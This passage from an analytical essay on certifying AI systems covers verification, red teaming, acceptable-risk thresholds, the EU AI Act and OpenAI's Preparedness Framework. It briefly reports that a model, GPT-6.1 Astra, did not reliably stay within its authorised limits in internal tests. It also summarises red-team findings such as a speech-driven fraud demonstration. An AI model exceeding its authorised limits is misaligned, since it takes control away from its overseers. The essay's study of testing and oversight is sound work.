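| What counts as an error | A mismatch with the requirement, or a mistake in the check | Also a question that misses what matters |

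How each activity ends is especially important for certification. A rulebook can specify that a system passes once a proof checker accepts the proof. It can also require a team to search for hazards for forty hours, but the team may still miss a serious one.

### Closed and open systems

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that people can verify only closed systems. In a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, the meanings of the symbols settle everything that bears on the conclusion. They were writing about computer models of nature, including groundwater models that officials wanted to use to decide whether a site could safely hold nuclear waste.

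"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" uses "verify" to mean showing that something is true, which is more than checking a program against its specification. The paper accepts that an algorithm inside a model may be verifiable, but argues that the whole model is an open system because it needs facts about the world that nobody knows completely. For example, engineers measure the rock at a few boreholes and have to guess what lies between them. The model also averages over details smaller than its grid, and the measurements themselves depend on assumptions about the instruments.

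If such a model makes a wrong prediction, its developers may not be able to tell which assumption is at fault. A correct prediction causes a subtler difficulty, because different models can make the same one. For example, the speed of groundwater through sand is roughly

speed = conductivity × slope of the water table / porosity

Conductivity measures how easily water passes through the sand, and porosity is the share of the sand's volume that consists of gaps. With a slope of 0.01, a conductivity of 10 metres a day and a porosity of 0.2, the water moves 0.5 metres a day. Doubling both the conductivity and the porosity leaves the speed unchanged but doubles the amount of water crossing each square metre, from 0.1 to 0.2 cubic metres a day. A modeller who compares only the speed with observations could have both values wrong by a factor of two and not notice.

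Oreskes and colleagues therefore prefer to speak of confirmation, which comes in degrees. They also cite a review of five cases in which researchers later compared a groundwater model's predictions with what happened. None of the models had predicted accurately. In several cases, the developers had adjusted the model to records too short to show the range of natural conditions.

Other modellers used the same words differently. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists called validation essential while others called it impossible. Much of this disagreement disappears once people say what they mean by validation. People can often establish that a model of an aquifer is good enough for a stated purpose, even though nobody can establish that it is true in every respect. Oreskes and colleagues would still ask who decides what is good enough.

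The argument applies as much to bridges as to AI, yet engineers certify bridges, because certification doesn't require the certainty that the argument rules out. The argument is more useful for explaining the purpose of operating conditions. By restricting the landing aid to clear daylight and a single runway, the authority tries to make the system closed enough for its checks to be informative. Whether daylight and the number of runways are the conditions that matter is an open question, and checks carried out within those conditions can't settle it.

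Oreskes and colleagues also think that confirmation is stronger when the observations are more varied. A team working on the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, had argued that tests outside the conditions relevant to the regulations waste resources and can lead people to reject adequate models. Oreskes and colleagues reply that such tests help establish a model's limits. An authority could therefore ask how the landing aid performs in fog, even though its certificate excludes fog. If the aid confidently reports the wrong position there, the authority has a reason to ask what happens in thin haze.

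### Shared criteria and fixed weights

People who agree on what makes a good answer may still disagree about which answer is best. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian of science Kuhn (1972) listed five criteria that scientists share for judging theories. A theory should be accurate, consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful in suggesting new findings. Kuhn argued that each criterion is imprecise and that they often conflict.

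His main example is the choice between Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's sun-centred system. Accuracy didn't favour Copernicus's system until Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the time relied on a stationary earth to explain why stones fall. Whether simplicity favoured Copernicus depended on how it was measured. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in both systems, but Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the broad pattern of its motion, while Ptolemy needed two.

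Kuhn thought that the criteria guide scientists without dictating their choice, and that the collective judgement of trained scientists deserves trust. A critic on a University of Pittsburgh seminar page, *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011* (2011), calls the essay deeply flawed and asks whether a list of values can answer the charge that Kuhn gives theory choice no basis in fact. The argument about certification requires only that competent people can share criteria and weigh them differently, which the historical cases show fairly well.

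An authority can prevent such disagreements by fixing the weights in advance. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that did this for floating platforms that support offshore wind turbines. Its system uses a language model to operate conventional engineering software, which generates a shape, calculates the stresses, and simulates wind and waves. If a design breaks a limit, the system changes it and tries again.

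Yu and colleagues call this a "verification-closed" regime because the system checks every proposal using fixed physical calculations and written limits. They contrast it with AI systems for scientific discovery, which propose ideas that somebody must test in a laboratory. Their system stops when a design scores at least 85 out of 100 overall and at least 60 on each of five measures. Steel use counts for 30% of the overall score, cost for 25%, and power capacity, ease of construction and fatigue life for 15% each.

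A design that scored 100 on everything except fatigue life, where it scored the minimum of 60, would score 94 overall. It could still be safe, since the system separately requires every design to meet its strength and fatigue limits. But the weights determine how much steel an additional year of fatigue life is worth, and another team could reasonably have chosen different ones. The rule produces one answer where Kuhn's astronomers had several, but that answer isn't necessarily the best one.

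The winning design used 8.1% less steel than a comparable platform designed by people, and the China Classification Society gave it approval in principle, which covers the concept but not the detailed design. This one approval is far too little evidence for Yu and colleagues' claim that their score faithfully predicts professional regulatory judgement. They submitted only their highest-scoring design, with 91 points, so nobody knows whether the society would have rejected one with 70. They also compared their scores for 11 existing projects with scores based on published rules. The two rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.717 (1 would mean identical rankings), but the researchers produced both sets of scores themselves.

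The approval took three rounds of questions from the society's experts, first about the reasons for the design and its stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and extreme weather. The researchers answered and refined the design before the society issued the certificate. Some of these questions may have come from a checklist, so the exchange doesn't prove that the experts used contextual judgement. But the experts still had doubts about the design after it had passed the system's own checks.

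Yu and colleagues say that their approach can be transferred to other fields, provided that engineers have software that reliably calculates how a design will behave, written criteria in the form of limits, and a set of existing designs for comparison. Earlier engineers had supplied all three for floating platforms.

### How engineers learned what to specify

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, described in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) how one set of written criteria came about. At the end of the First World War, pilots could tell whether an aircraft handled well, but designers couldn't turn their opinions into numbers to design for.

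After a disturbance, an aircraft may slowly rise and fall, and engineers could calculate how quickly this oscillation would die away. In the 1930s, American government researchers measured it in eight aircraft and found no clear connection with what pilots thought of their handling. Requiring the oscillation to die away quickly seemed natural, and the requirement would have been precise and easy to check, but it would have been largely irrelevant.

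Pilots cared much more about how hard they had to pull on the control stick in a turn or when coming out of a dive. Engineers eventually expressed this as stick force per g, the extra pull needed for each additional multiple of the force of gravity. By 1943, the American armed services had handling specifications that used measurable quantities like this one, so a test pilot with the right instruments could check a new aircraft against them.

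This routine check became possible only after about 25 years of open-ended inquiry, during which engineers changed the question, the measurements and the standard of success. So the distinction between verification and inquiry isn't the same as the one between engineering and science. Like the slow oscillation, benchmark scores for AI agents may turn out to be something people measured because they knew how to.

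One proposal would have an AI system do more of this engineering. The machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI", which would form theories about the world from evidence without acting in it. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) proposes developing an "Engineer AI" alongside it, which could only design devices, such as computer programs. The Engineer AI would supply a theory of how each device works, simple enough for people to prove general statements about its behaviour. Conventional software would check the proofs before anyone used the device.

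To show why a theory is needed, Worden describes a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, 120 entries are correct, but any of the others could be wrong. An ordinary calculator follows a known method, and people can prove that the method works for every pair of numbers. Tests then only have to show that the calculator follows the method.

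Worden thinks that large neural networks are like the table, so a passed test shows nothing about any other case. This goes too far, because verifiers have proved properties of smaller networks for whole ranges of inputs, and random tests can support claims about how often a system fails. But these claims cover only the properties and conditions that somebody chose to examine. Engineers can also use a good theory to decide which conditions to examine.

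To illustrate his proposal, Worden gave several online AI services a problem in geometry. A circle crosses the horizontal axis at a and b, and one of the two points where it crosses the vertical axis is c. The task was to write a program that computes the circle's area and to explain why the program is correct. Most services succeeded, but some programs were wrong and some explanations didn't match the program. The correct formula is

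area = π × (h² + (a − b)²/4), where h = (c² + ab)/(2c)

With a = 2, b = 6 and c = 3, h is 3.5 and the area is about 51.

The formula also reveals a gap in the problem, because it fails when c is zero. The circle then passes through the point where the axes cross, so either a or b is also zero, and infinitely many circles fit the remaining values. Anyone trying to prove the program correct for all values would notice this at the division by c. Formal verification can therefore reveal a failure that nobody was looking for, but it would not reveal that the customer actually wanted the circumference.

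Worden accepts that an Engineer AI would need to discuss requirements with its users. It would also need a model of the world that includes people and institutions, and he calls building one a daunting research challenge. His proposal therefore relies on open-ended inquiry for much of the content of the assumptions in its proofs. He himself stresses that science and engineering are similar, since both construct theories and test them against observations.

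### Hazard analysis and red teaming

Safety engineers have developed methods for finding hazards that nobody has listed. In a hazard and operability study, which originated in the chemical industry, a team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "reverse" to each part of a design. For the triage model, "late" might prompt a nurse to ask what happens if a blood test result arrives after the model has ranked the patient. "More" might suggest a coach crash that brings in forty patients at once.

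The procedure is explicit enough for an assessor to confirm that the team applied every word to every part, but the answers depend on the team's experience. A team that has never worked through a major accident may write "more patients, longer wait" and move on, while a more experienced team might remember that tired staff stop checking the model's recommendations.

Red teaming is a less structured search, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, as an attacker or a careless user might. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft, distinguishes red teaming from safety benchmarking. A benchmark measures already defined kinds of harm on a fixed set of examples, whereas a red team can discover new kinds and examine how harm depends on the setting in which people use a product.

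For example, the Microsoft team wanted to know whether a language model could help to automate fraud. They connected one to software that recognises and produces speech, and built a demonstration that could try to deceive someone in conversation. Scoring the model on a list of forbidden questions would not have revealed this risk, because the danger came from combining the model with the speech software. They also examined how chatbots respond to people in distress. They were still working with specialists on guidelines for such tests, so the standard of success was not yet settled.

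Some of their findings fit the contrast less well, because part of a red team's work is verification that somebody should have done earlier. In one video-processing product, the team found an outdated software component that let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a specially prepared file. This was a known type of weakness, and a routine check of component versions could have caught it.

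The Microsoft paper is also a company's account of its own work. Its cases are instructive, but it doesn't compare how many serious failures red teams and benchmarks find for the same effort. Independent evidence suggests that fixed tests miss some important failures. In 2026, evaluators encountered agent behaviour that their tests had not been designed to detect.

Red teams increasingly use software to generate attacks and judge the responses, and Microsoft has published a tool for this. This automates part of the search without formalising it. A language model can try ten thousand attacks in a night even though nobody has written a rule for which attacks are worth trying. The authority can repeat any attack that works. If none works, it has to decide how much to infer from ten thousand failed attacks, which may all be variations on the same idea.

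### Standards for an open-ended search

A search that follows no fixed method can still have standards. Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938) separated how people arrive at an idea, the context of discovery, from how they show that it is correct, the context of justification. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but other chemists accepted the structure because of the evidence.

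*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) applies this distinction to research by AI agents. Mo would let agents explore freely, but have humans review their work more closely once somebody wants to assert a result. Red teaming can work in the same way. A tester may try an attack on a hunch, but anybody can repeat it and see whether it works. A repeatable attack can therefore be a sound reason to refuse a certificate, even if the tester followed no rules in finding it.

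This helps less when the search finds nothing, because there is no attack to repeat. The authority then has to assess how the team searched. Mo recommends automatically recording what agents do, including their prompts, outputs and decisions. In one evaluation of automated research systems that Mo cites, reviewers needed the records and the code to detect problems that were easy to overlook in the finished papers, such as a biased choice of benchmarks. A certifier could likewise demand the full record of a red-team exercise and see that all ten thousand attacks were in English.

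In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. By this standard, a red team that finds no flaws provides good evidence that there are none if it would very likely have found any that existed.

An authority could try to measure how well a testing team finds flaws by planting some. Suppose engineers secretly add 20 known flaws to a copy of the system and the team finds 16. The team's estimated chance of finding a flaw is 80%, although with only 20 flaws the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. If a second team is equally good and its misses are independent of the first team's, the chance that both miss a given flaw is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. A rulebook could require the authority to accept clean reports only from teams that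 find a stated share of the planted flaws.

The estimate applies only to flaws that resemble the planted ones, which somebody had to think of. A team might find every programming error that the engineers added to the triage model and never ask whether the finger clip works equally well on all skin. Engineers can't plant a kind of failure that nobody has yet described, so they can't measure how often a search would detect it. Mayo's standard still makes sense for such failures, but the authority can't calculate whether a search meets it.

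In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes eight principles for alignment research, which studies how to keep the goals and behaviour of AI systems acceptable to people. Navaie draws on Mayo and on Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their theories. Under the principles, researchers would treat a claim of safety as a conjecture that must survive serious attempts to refute it. Red-team review would be the default, and for any major claim, researchers would also have to commission at least one independent team to repeat the work and try to break the result.

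Reviewers score a paper on each principle from 0 to 2. In a trial on eight papers, their agreement was 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people can apply written rules fairly consistently when judging how an open-ended investigation was conducted.

Navaie also examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study. None cited an independent check of its main claim. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and all four came from areas that study such testing. One person did all the scoring, and with a sample this small, the true share of papers citing independent checks could be as high as about 28%. Even so, the pilot is some evidence that researchers seldom do what the principles would require.

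Navaie offers the principles to make claims easier to audit, not to certify systems, because no finite set of tests can cover the effectively unlimited range of inputs a capable system can receive. A high score shows that researchers looked hard and reported honestly. Rules can govern who searches, for how long, with what access and with what records. The searchers must still decide where to look, and the authority must decide what it means if they find nothing.

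### A difference of kind or of maturity

The findings of an inquiry can become tests. Once researchers know about the finger clip's fault, a regulator can require manufacturers to compare its readings with blood samples from patients with different skin tones. After the Microsoft team's discovery, a firm can scan every product for outdated video software. If this happens often enough, verification may gradually replace inquiry, and the current need for open-ended searching would be a sign that AI is a young technology.

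In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen distinguishes confirmatory research, which tests a prediction made in advance, from exploratory research, which varies something that works and observes the result. Research on neural networks is mostly exploratory. Aircraft testing builds on a theory that constrains how an aircraft can behave, whereas AI testing has to substitute for understanding. For example, researchers have no generally reliable way to tell when an input differs too much from the training data for a network to handle it.

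Better theories would narrow the search for unknown failures by letting engineers predict which inputs are likely to make a network fail. Engineers could then focus their tests on those inputs, just as aircraft designers know which speeds and loads to examine. Researchers have found a few useful regularities. For example, they can often predict how a network's average error will fall as they increase its size and training data, but these predictions don't identify the rare input that causes a disaster.

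There are also reasons to expect some of the difference to remain. Nguyen considers the possibility that large networks have no short description that people could understand. If so, the field could mature for a century without developing the kind of theory that aeronautics has. Mao and Hong (2025), in *Developing a Grounded View of AI*, argue that conventional software is good if it does what its requirements state, but that for most real inputs nobody can define in advance what an AI system should produce. The second claim is overstated, because a requirement doesn't have to name one correct output. The rule about checking a user's identity before opening any records covers many conversations that nobody has foreseen. The claim is more convincing for a general-purpose assistant, because its users keep finding new things to ask of it.

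The Boeing 737 MAX shows that certification can miss dangerous failures even in a mature field. Civil aviation had decades of experience, detailed standards and well-understood physics, but the manufacturer changed the aircraft, which created a new and dangerous interaction between the sensor, the automatic function and the pilots. Mature fields need less open-ended inquiry for products that resemble earlier ones, but they need it again whenever something important changes. AI developers change their systems much more often than aircraft manufacturers do, so AI certification will probably need such inquiry more often.

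So the two activities differ in kind, since one starts from a requirement and the other may have to discover what to require. How much of each a certificate needs depends largely on how mature the technology is and how novel the product is. This supports the need for contextual judgement, but it doesn't show that a rule could never produce the final verdict. An authority could require a hazard study and two red-team exercises of a stated length, and then certify any system in which these revealed no serious problem. If the rule also defined "serious", the verdict would follow from it.

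Such a rule would sometimes certify a system with a dangerous fault that nobody had found. As with hazard workshops, the record of similar products could show how often this happens, but a new kind of AI agent may have no comparable record. Even with a comparable record, somebody would have to decide what rate is low enough.

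## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

An authority can know a system's failure rate precisely and still not know whether to certify it. The rate is an estimate that more data can correct, but accepting it means deciding that a manufacturer may expose people to that risk, and data about the system can't settle that decision.

### One set of numbers, several verdicts

Suppose a regulator is considering an automatic braking system for cars, and every expert agrees on its effects. Each year it would prevent 100 injuries to pedestrians. It would also sometimes brake for a shadow, and each year 10 motorcyclists who would otherwise have been unharmed would be injured when they ran into the back of a car. Assume all these injuries are equally serious.

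A regulator who wants as few injuries as possible will certify the system because it reduces total injuries by 90, but one who thinks a safety measure must not make any group less safe will refuse because motorcyclists suffer 10 injuries they would otherwise have avoided. The two regulators agree on every fact, so further testing could not resolve their disagreement.

A third regulator might cap the risk the system adds for any one person at, say, 1 in 10,000 a year. If 150,000 motorcyclists use the roads, each faces an average extra risk of 1 in 15,000, and the regulator certifies the system. If only 50,000 do, the average extra risk is 1 in 5,000, and the regulator refuses, although the totals are the same.

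A fourth regulator might ask whether the manufacturer has done everything it reasonably can. Suppose the system could wait for a second sensor to confirm each obstacle. This would avoid 8 of the 10 new injuries, but because of the delay, the system would prevent only 95 of the original 100. The total would then fall by 93 instead of 90. If the sensor is cheap, this regulator refuses the first version even though it would do a lot of good.

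The case for counting totals is that refusing the system leaves 100 pedestrians injured each year to protect 10 motorcyclists. Regulators already approve vaccines that in rare cases harm people who would have stayed healthy. But most people who take the risk of a vaccine also get its protection, whereas the motorcyclists gain nothing from the braking system while they are riding and never agreed to it. A manufacturer that only has to show a net benefit also has little reason to stop the car from braking for shadows.

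*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland who knew about certification and about methods for explaining AI decisions. One expert, P1, said that engineers now set a threshold for a value such as safety, analyse the whole system and change the design if it misses the threshold. P1 thought that nobody can yet determine such thresholds well enough for AI, and expected AI to push certification towards considering total harm. An authority might therefore have to ask whether using AI is likely to result in fewer injuries or deaths overall.

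This is one person's speculation, paraphrased by the researchers. Interviewees more often wanted clear requirements, such as specific metrics. P1's proposal also doesn't avoid the difficulty that motivates it. To predict that the braking system will reduce injuries by 90, an authority needs to know how often the system fails and how many people would be injured without it. Comparing totals is easier than setting a threshold only when the system is already in use and someone is recording the injuries.

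### What a number written into law can settle

A legislature could choose both the principle and the number. If a statute limits the extra risk to 1 in 10,000 a year and specifies how to calculate it, assessors only have to do the arithmetic. Legislators would exercise judgement once, when they set the number, as people do when they set the assumed braking rate in a driving rule.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive partly formalised this decision in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It suggested that an activity should not normally expose a member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year, and that most people accept risks below 1 in a million. Between these figures, a firm must reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The figures are guidelines, but they limit most of the argument to risks between them.

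American law on food dyes and cosmetics went further. In 1960, Congress banned any colour additive that causes cancer in people or animals. The Food and Drug Administration later tried to allow two dyes after estimating lifetime cancer risks of at most 1 in 9 million for one and 1 in 19 billion for the other. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could not allow them, because the statute made no exception for trivial risks.

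As the rule's supporters wanted, the agency could not waive it under pressure from manufacturers, and anyone who disliked the outcome knew that Congress was responsible. But the outcome had very little to do with how much harm the dyes would cause. In 1996, Congress replaced a similar rule for pesticide residues with a requirement of "reasonable certainty" of no harm, which leaves more to the regulator's judgement.

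Critics point out that thresholds need an agreed measure of harm. The braking example treated all injuries as equal, but a statute would have to specify how many broken wrists count as much as one case of paralysis. The harm done by a program that wrongly rejects asylum applications is even harder to measure.

Thresholds also depend on the conditions of use staying stable. If the number of motorcyclists doubles, the same braking system may cause 20 injuries instead of 10. A regulator can deal with this by measuring again every year. Setting a threshold for a general-purpose language model is harder, because the people who set a limit on failures per use don't know what the uses will be.

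Even with an agreed measure, the estimate is uncertain. If a system causes 10 injuries in a trial year, its true average could plausibly be from about 5 to 18. With 150,000 motorcyclists, 10 injuries a year are within the limit of 1 in 10,000, but 18 are not. The statute therefore has to specify whether assessors should use the best estimate or the upper end of the range.

A statute can set a number for acceptable risk, define injuries and require regular measurements. The objections to a single number are strong if it covers all AI, but much weaker if it covers one class of product. A legislature that sets such a number decides for itself how much risk people must tolerate, much as Li and colleagues want people or institutions to keep authority over a system's goals.

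### Who decides under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets no such number. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the rules on risk management for high-risk systems, as amended up to July 2026. The provider, usually the firm that develops a system or sells it under its own name, must take measures so that the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgement or on what principle.

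Other parts of the article narrow the choice. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks by design as far as technically feasible, so the supplier of a triage model can't ignore a feasible repair just because the model already does more good than harm. They must also test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The supplier still proposes the threshold, but must do so before the test, so it can't choose one that it knows the model has passed.

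The Commission's original proposal required that "any" residual risk be judged acceptable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act* called that approach unworkable and supported amendments adding reasonableness, a comparison of costs and benefits, more involvement of the people affected, and guidance from regulators. The final article refers to the "relevant" residual risk and covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or information, but it doesn't tell providers to weigh costs against benefits.

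The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Authorities presume that a provider that follows one has met the corresponding legal requirement (the "presumption of conformity"). CEN and CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The Act does not set these levels either, so each provider has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

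One supplier of triage models could therefore accept missing 1 emergency in 200, and another could accept 1 in 50. The draft does expect providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. If most competing models miss 1 in 500, the second supplier will struggle to defend its figure. But this comparison is only between a product and its rivals, and all of them might miss too many emergencies.

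It is not obvious that the committees should have chosen a number. P1 and another expert interviewed by Fresz and colleagues argued that standards bodies are used to technical questions, while society should debate ethical values politically. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). But leaving the number to each provider gives the public even less say.

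The standards are also late. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The delay was one reason lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

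By early December 2026, the Commission had published the reference to only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that following this standard creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17. That article concerns how a provider organises its work, so the presumption doesn't cover a decision that a risk is acceptable.

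The risk management standard was still a draft. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 November as the end of the public consultation in Germany. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) had decided that AI standards could skip the final vote if the consultation went well. Comments would then be considered only for the next version, so objections to a missing risk level might come too late to change the first version.

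Outside bodies will check only some of these decisions. According to VDE, a German engineering association, most categories of listed uses require only internal control, in which the provider assesses its own system. For biometric systems, a provider can use internal control if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out assessments.

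Triage of emergency patients is on the list, in a category that uses internal control. A triage model that is also a medical device may need an outside assessment under device law. But Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that if a product law lets manufacturers assess their own products, including high-risk AI doesn't by itself change that. Standards bodies don't count self-assessment as certification.

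General-purpose models have no harmonised standard, and as of October 2026 the European Commission had not asked for one. It refers providers to a code of practice instead. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the code's commitment to allocate four responsibilities within the firm: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The study turns this commitment into a detailed checklist. An assessor can confirm that each risk has an owner without knowing whether that owner accepts too much risk.

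### Auditors and developers

In the United States, Illinois and California both signed laws on outside audits of AI in 2026. How much such a law can achieve depends on what it requires auditors to check. An auditor checking whether a developer followed its own safety plan can compare the plan with records of what the staff did, and much of this work can follow explicit rules. But a developer that follows a lax plan perfectly will pass. To catch it, the law must also require the auditor to assess whether the plan keeps the risk low enough, and it must either set a standard of acceptable risk or leave the auditor to choose one.

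OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a plan of this kind. Its 2025 version defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. A model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, both during development and after release. Somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how much reduction in risk is sufficient.

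OpenAI applied these levels to GPT-6 Astra in 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI acted without proof that the model was so capable, which matters because tests of dangerous capabilities are often inconclusive. When they are, safeguards start sooner if a threshold applies until evaluators have ruled out the capability than if it applies only once they have demonstrated it.

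*Path to Astra* describes how OpenAI designated Astra on 1 September as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. OpenAI could still release a model at the Critical level, but it had to judge whether the risk was acceptable with these restrictions in place, and it decided that it was.

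In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had abandoned plans to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The Critical level covers a model's capabilities, but this problem was with the model's behaviour. Rules based only on capability levels could have treated this model and the previous one alike.

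OpenAI gave up a planned product in this case, so its judgement doesn't always favour its sales. But it also writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. The 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. This makes some sense to a regulator concerned with total harm, since a second dangerous model may add little to the harm from the first. A regulator who objects to exposing people to new risks would not accept a competitor's release as a justification.

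### Permissions that widen with evidence

The authority can accept risk in stages. Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, propose dynamic certification, in which a certificate first covers a few uses in a few settings and then widens as evidence accumulates. The authority can also narrow or revoke it if performance declines or a new risk appears. Similarly, drug regulators usually approve a new drug for narrow uses before extending them.

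For a delivery robot, they describe a sequence of tests. Engineers first write a formal model of the robot and its required behaviour, which can reveal conflicts such as that between fast delivery and safe speeds in a crowd. They refine the design in simulations, then take the robot to a closed street or a purpose-built test site, where they create situations in which it is likely to fail. The robot works on ordinary streets only after these tests. At any stage, the engineers may need to go back and revise the model, the robot or the requirements.

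Another of their examples is a drone that starts with daytime flights over the countryside and later gets permission to fly at night or over more densely populated areas. Some invented numbers show how an authority might turn this into a rule. Suppose the authority allows each flight at most a 1 in a million chance of injuring someone on the ground, and 1 in 1,000 crashes in the countryside injures someone. The drone may then crash on at most 1 in 1,000 flights, and 2,995 flights without a crash would show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit.

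In a town, 1 crash in 20 might hit someone. At the same crash rate, the risk would be 1 in 20,000 per flight, which is 50 times the limit. To stay within the limit, the drone would have to crash on fewer than 1 flight in 50,000, and the authority would need about 150,000 flights without a crash to show this. A machine could count the flights and extend the permission automatically.

However, these calculations assume that the drone crashes as rarely in a town as in the countryside. Tall buildings can block its radio signal and create gusts it has never flown in. Either an engineer has to judge how much rural flights reveal about urban ones, or the authority has to allow some flights in town before it knows the risk. People who live under the first routes are in effect taking part in an experiment. The authority could choose routes over warehouses or ask the residents first.

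Bakirtzis and colleagues want clear thresholds for widening and narrowing permissions. These would help most when new evidence suggests that a system is less safe than expected. Once a hospital depends on drones to deliver blood, grounding them disrupts its supply, and officials may be tempted to wait for another month of data. A rule written before the first flight could require them to suspend urban flights after a stated number of crashes. It could also cover what happens when a software update makes data from earlier flights less relevant.

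The AI Act contains a limited version of this idea. According to VDE, a provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification of a high-risk system, unless it determined and documented the change in advance. The provider of a triage model could therefore plan to retrain it every year within stated limits. Those limits need to be well chosen, because the provider does not have to repeat the assessment while the model stays within them.

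### When a valid proof misleads

A drone operator whose permissions depend on its record has a reason to improve that record dishonestly. Cryptography can prevent some of this. For example, a developer can publish a digital fingerprint of its model and a proof that the model with that fingerprint achieved a stated score on a stated test. A regulator can check the proof without seeing the model, which the developer may want to keep secret.

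*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) argues that such techniques can weaken accountability. To make a governance problem verifiable, researchers have to translate it into something a computer can check. The paper finds systematic fallacies in the assumptions behind these translations. Dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes, and people may then trust a claim because it went through a technical process that never addressed their concern.

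The braking system shows how this might happen. The manufacturer gives a valid proof that its software caused only 10 injuries to motorcyclists in a simulated year, but the simulation counts only those who hit the car and leaves out those who swerve and fall. If the manufacturer had simply claimed the figure, the regulator might have asked how it counted injuries, but a mathematical proof makes that question seem unnecessary.

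*Position* (2026), which proposes standard machine-readable records of an AI system's risks, accepts part of this point. It separates the integrity of a record, which cryptography can guarantee, from its truthfulness, which outsiders must validate. It warns that unverified records could become "compliance theater", and proposes adding audits and spot checks to the cryptography. It also suggests that regulators would no longer need to trust the developer's claims directly, only the integrity of the chain of verification, but that requires somebody in the chain to have checked how the manufacturer counted.

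Existing certification has the same weakness. Two experts in the study by Fresz and colleagues said that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence satisfies the standard, but have no process for checking whether the evidence is correct. Cryptography would at least make it harder to alter a result after the test. Whether this gain outweighs the misplaced trust probably depends on how regulators use the time they save. If they use it to examine the choice of test, a verified score is better than an unverified one.

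Paris and colleagues want to keep verification, and they call for rigorous processes that combine technical and non-technical methods. A regulator could accept the proof of the braking system's score and still require a named engineer to explain publicly why the simulation left out the motorcyclists who swerved.

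## How reliable expert judgement is and whether machines can supply it

Certification rules leave many decisions to experts, which works only if the experts decide well. Psychologists have compared experts with simple rules for almost a century, and the experts have seldom done better.

### Experts against simple rules

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes one of the earliest comparisons of expert judgement with a mechanical rule, a 1928 study of 3,000 people on parole from Illinois prisons. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the type of crime, and counted how many were favourable in the opinion of experts. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at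 predicting who would fail, and failures are what a certifier most needs to predict. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided.

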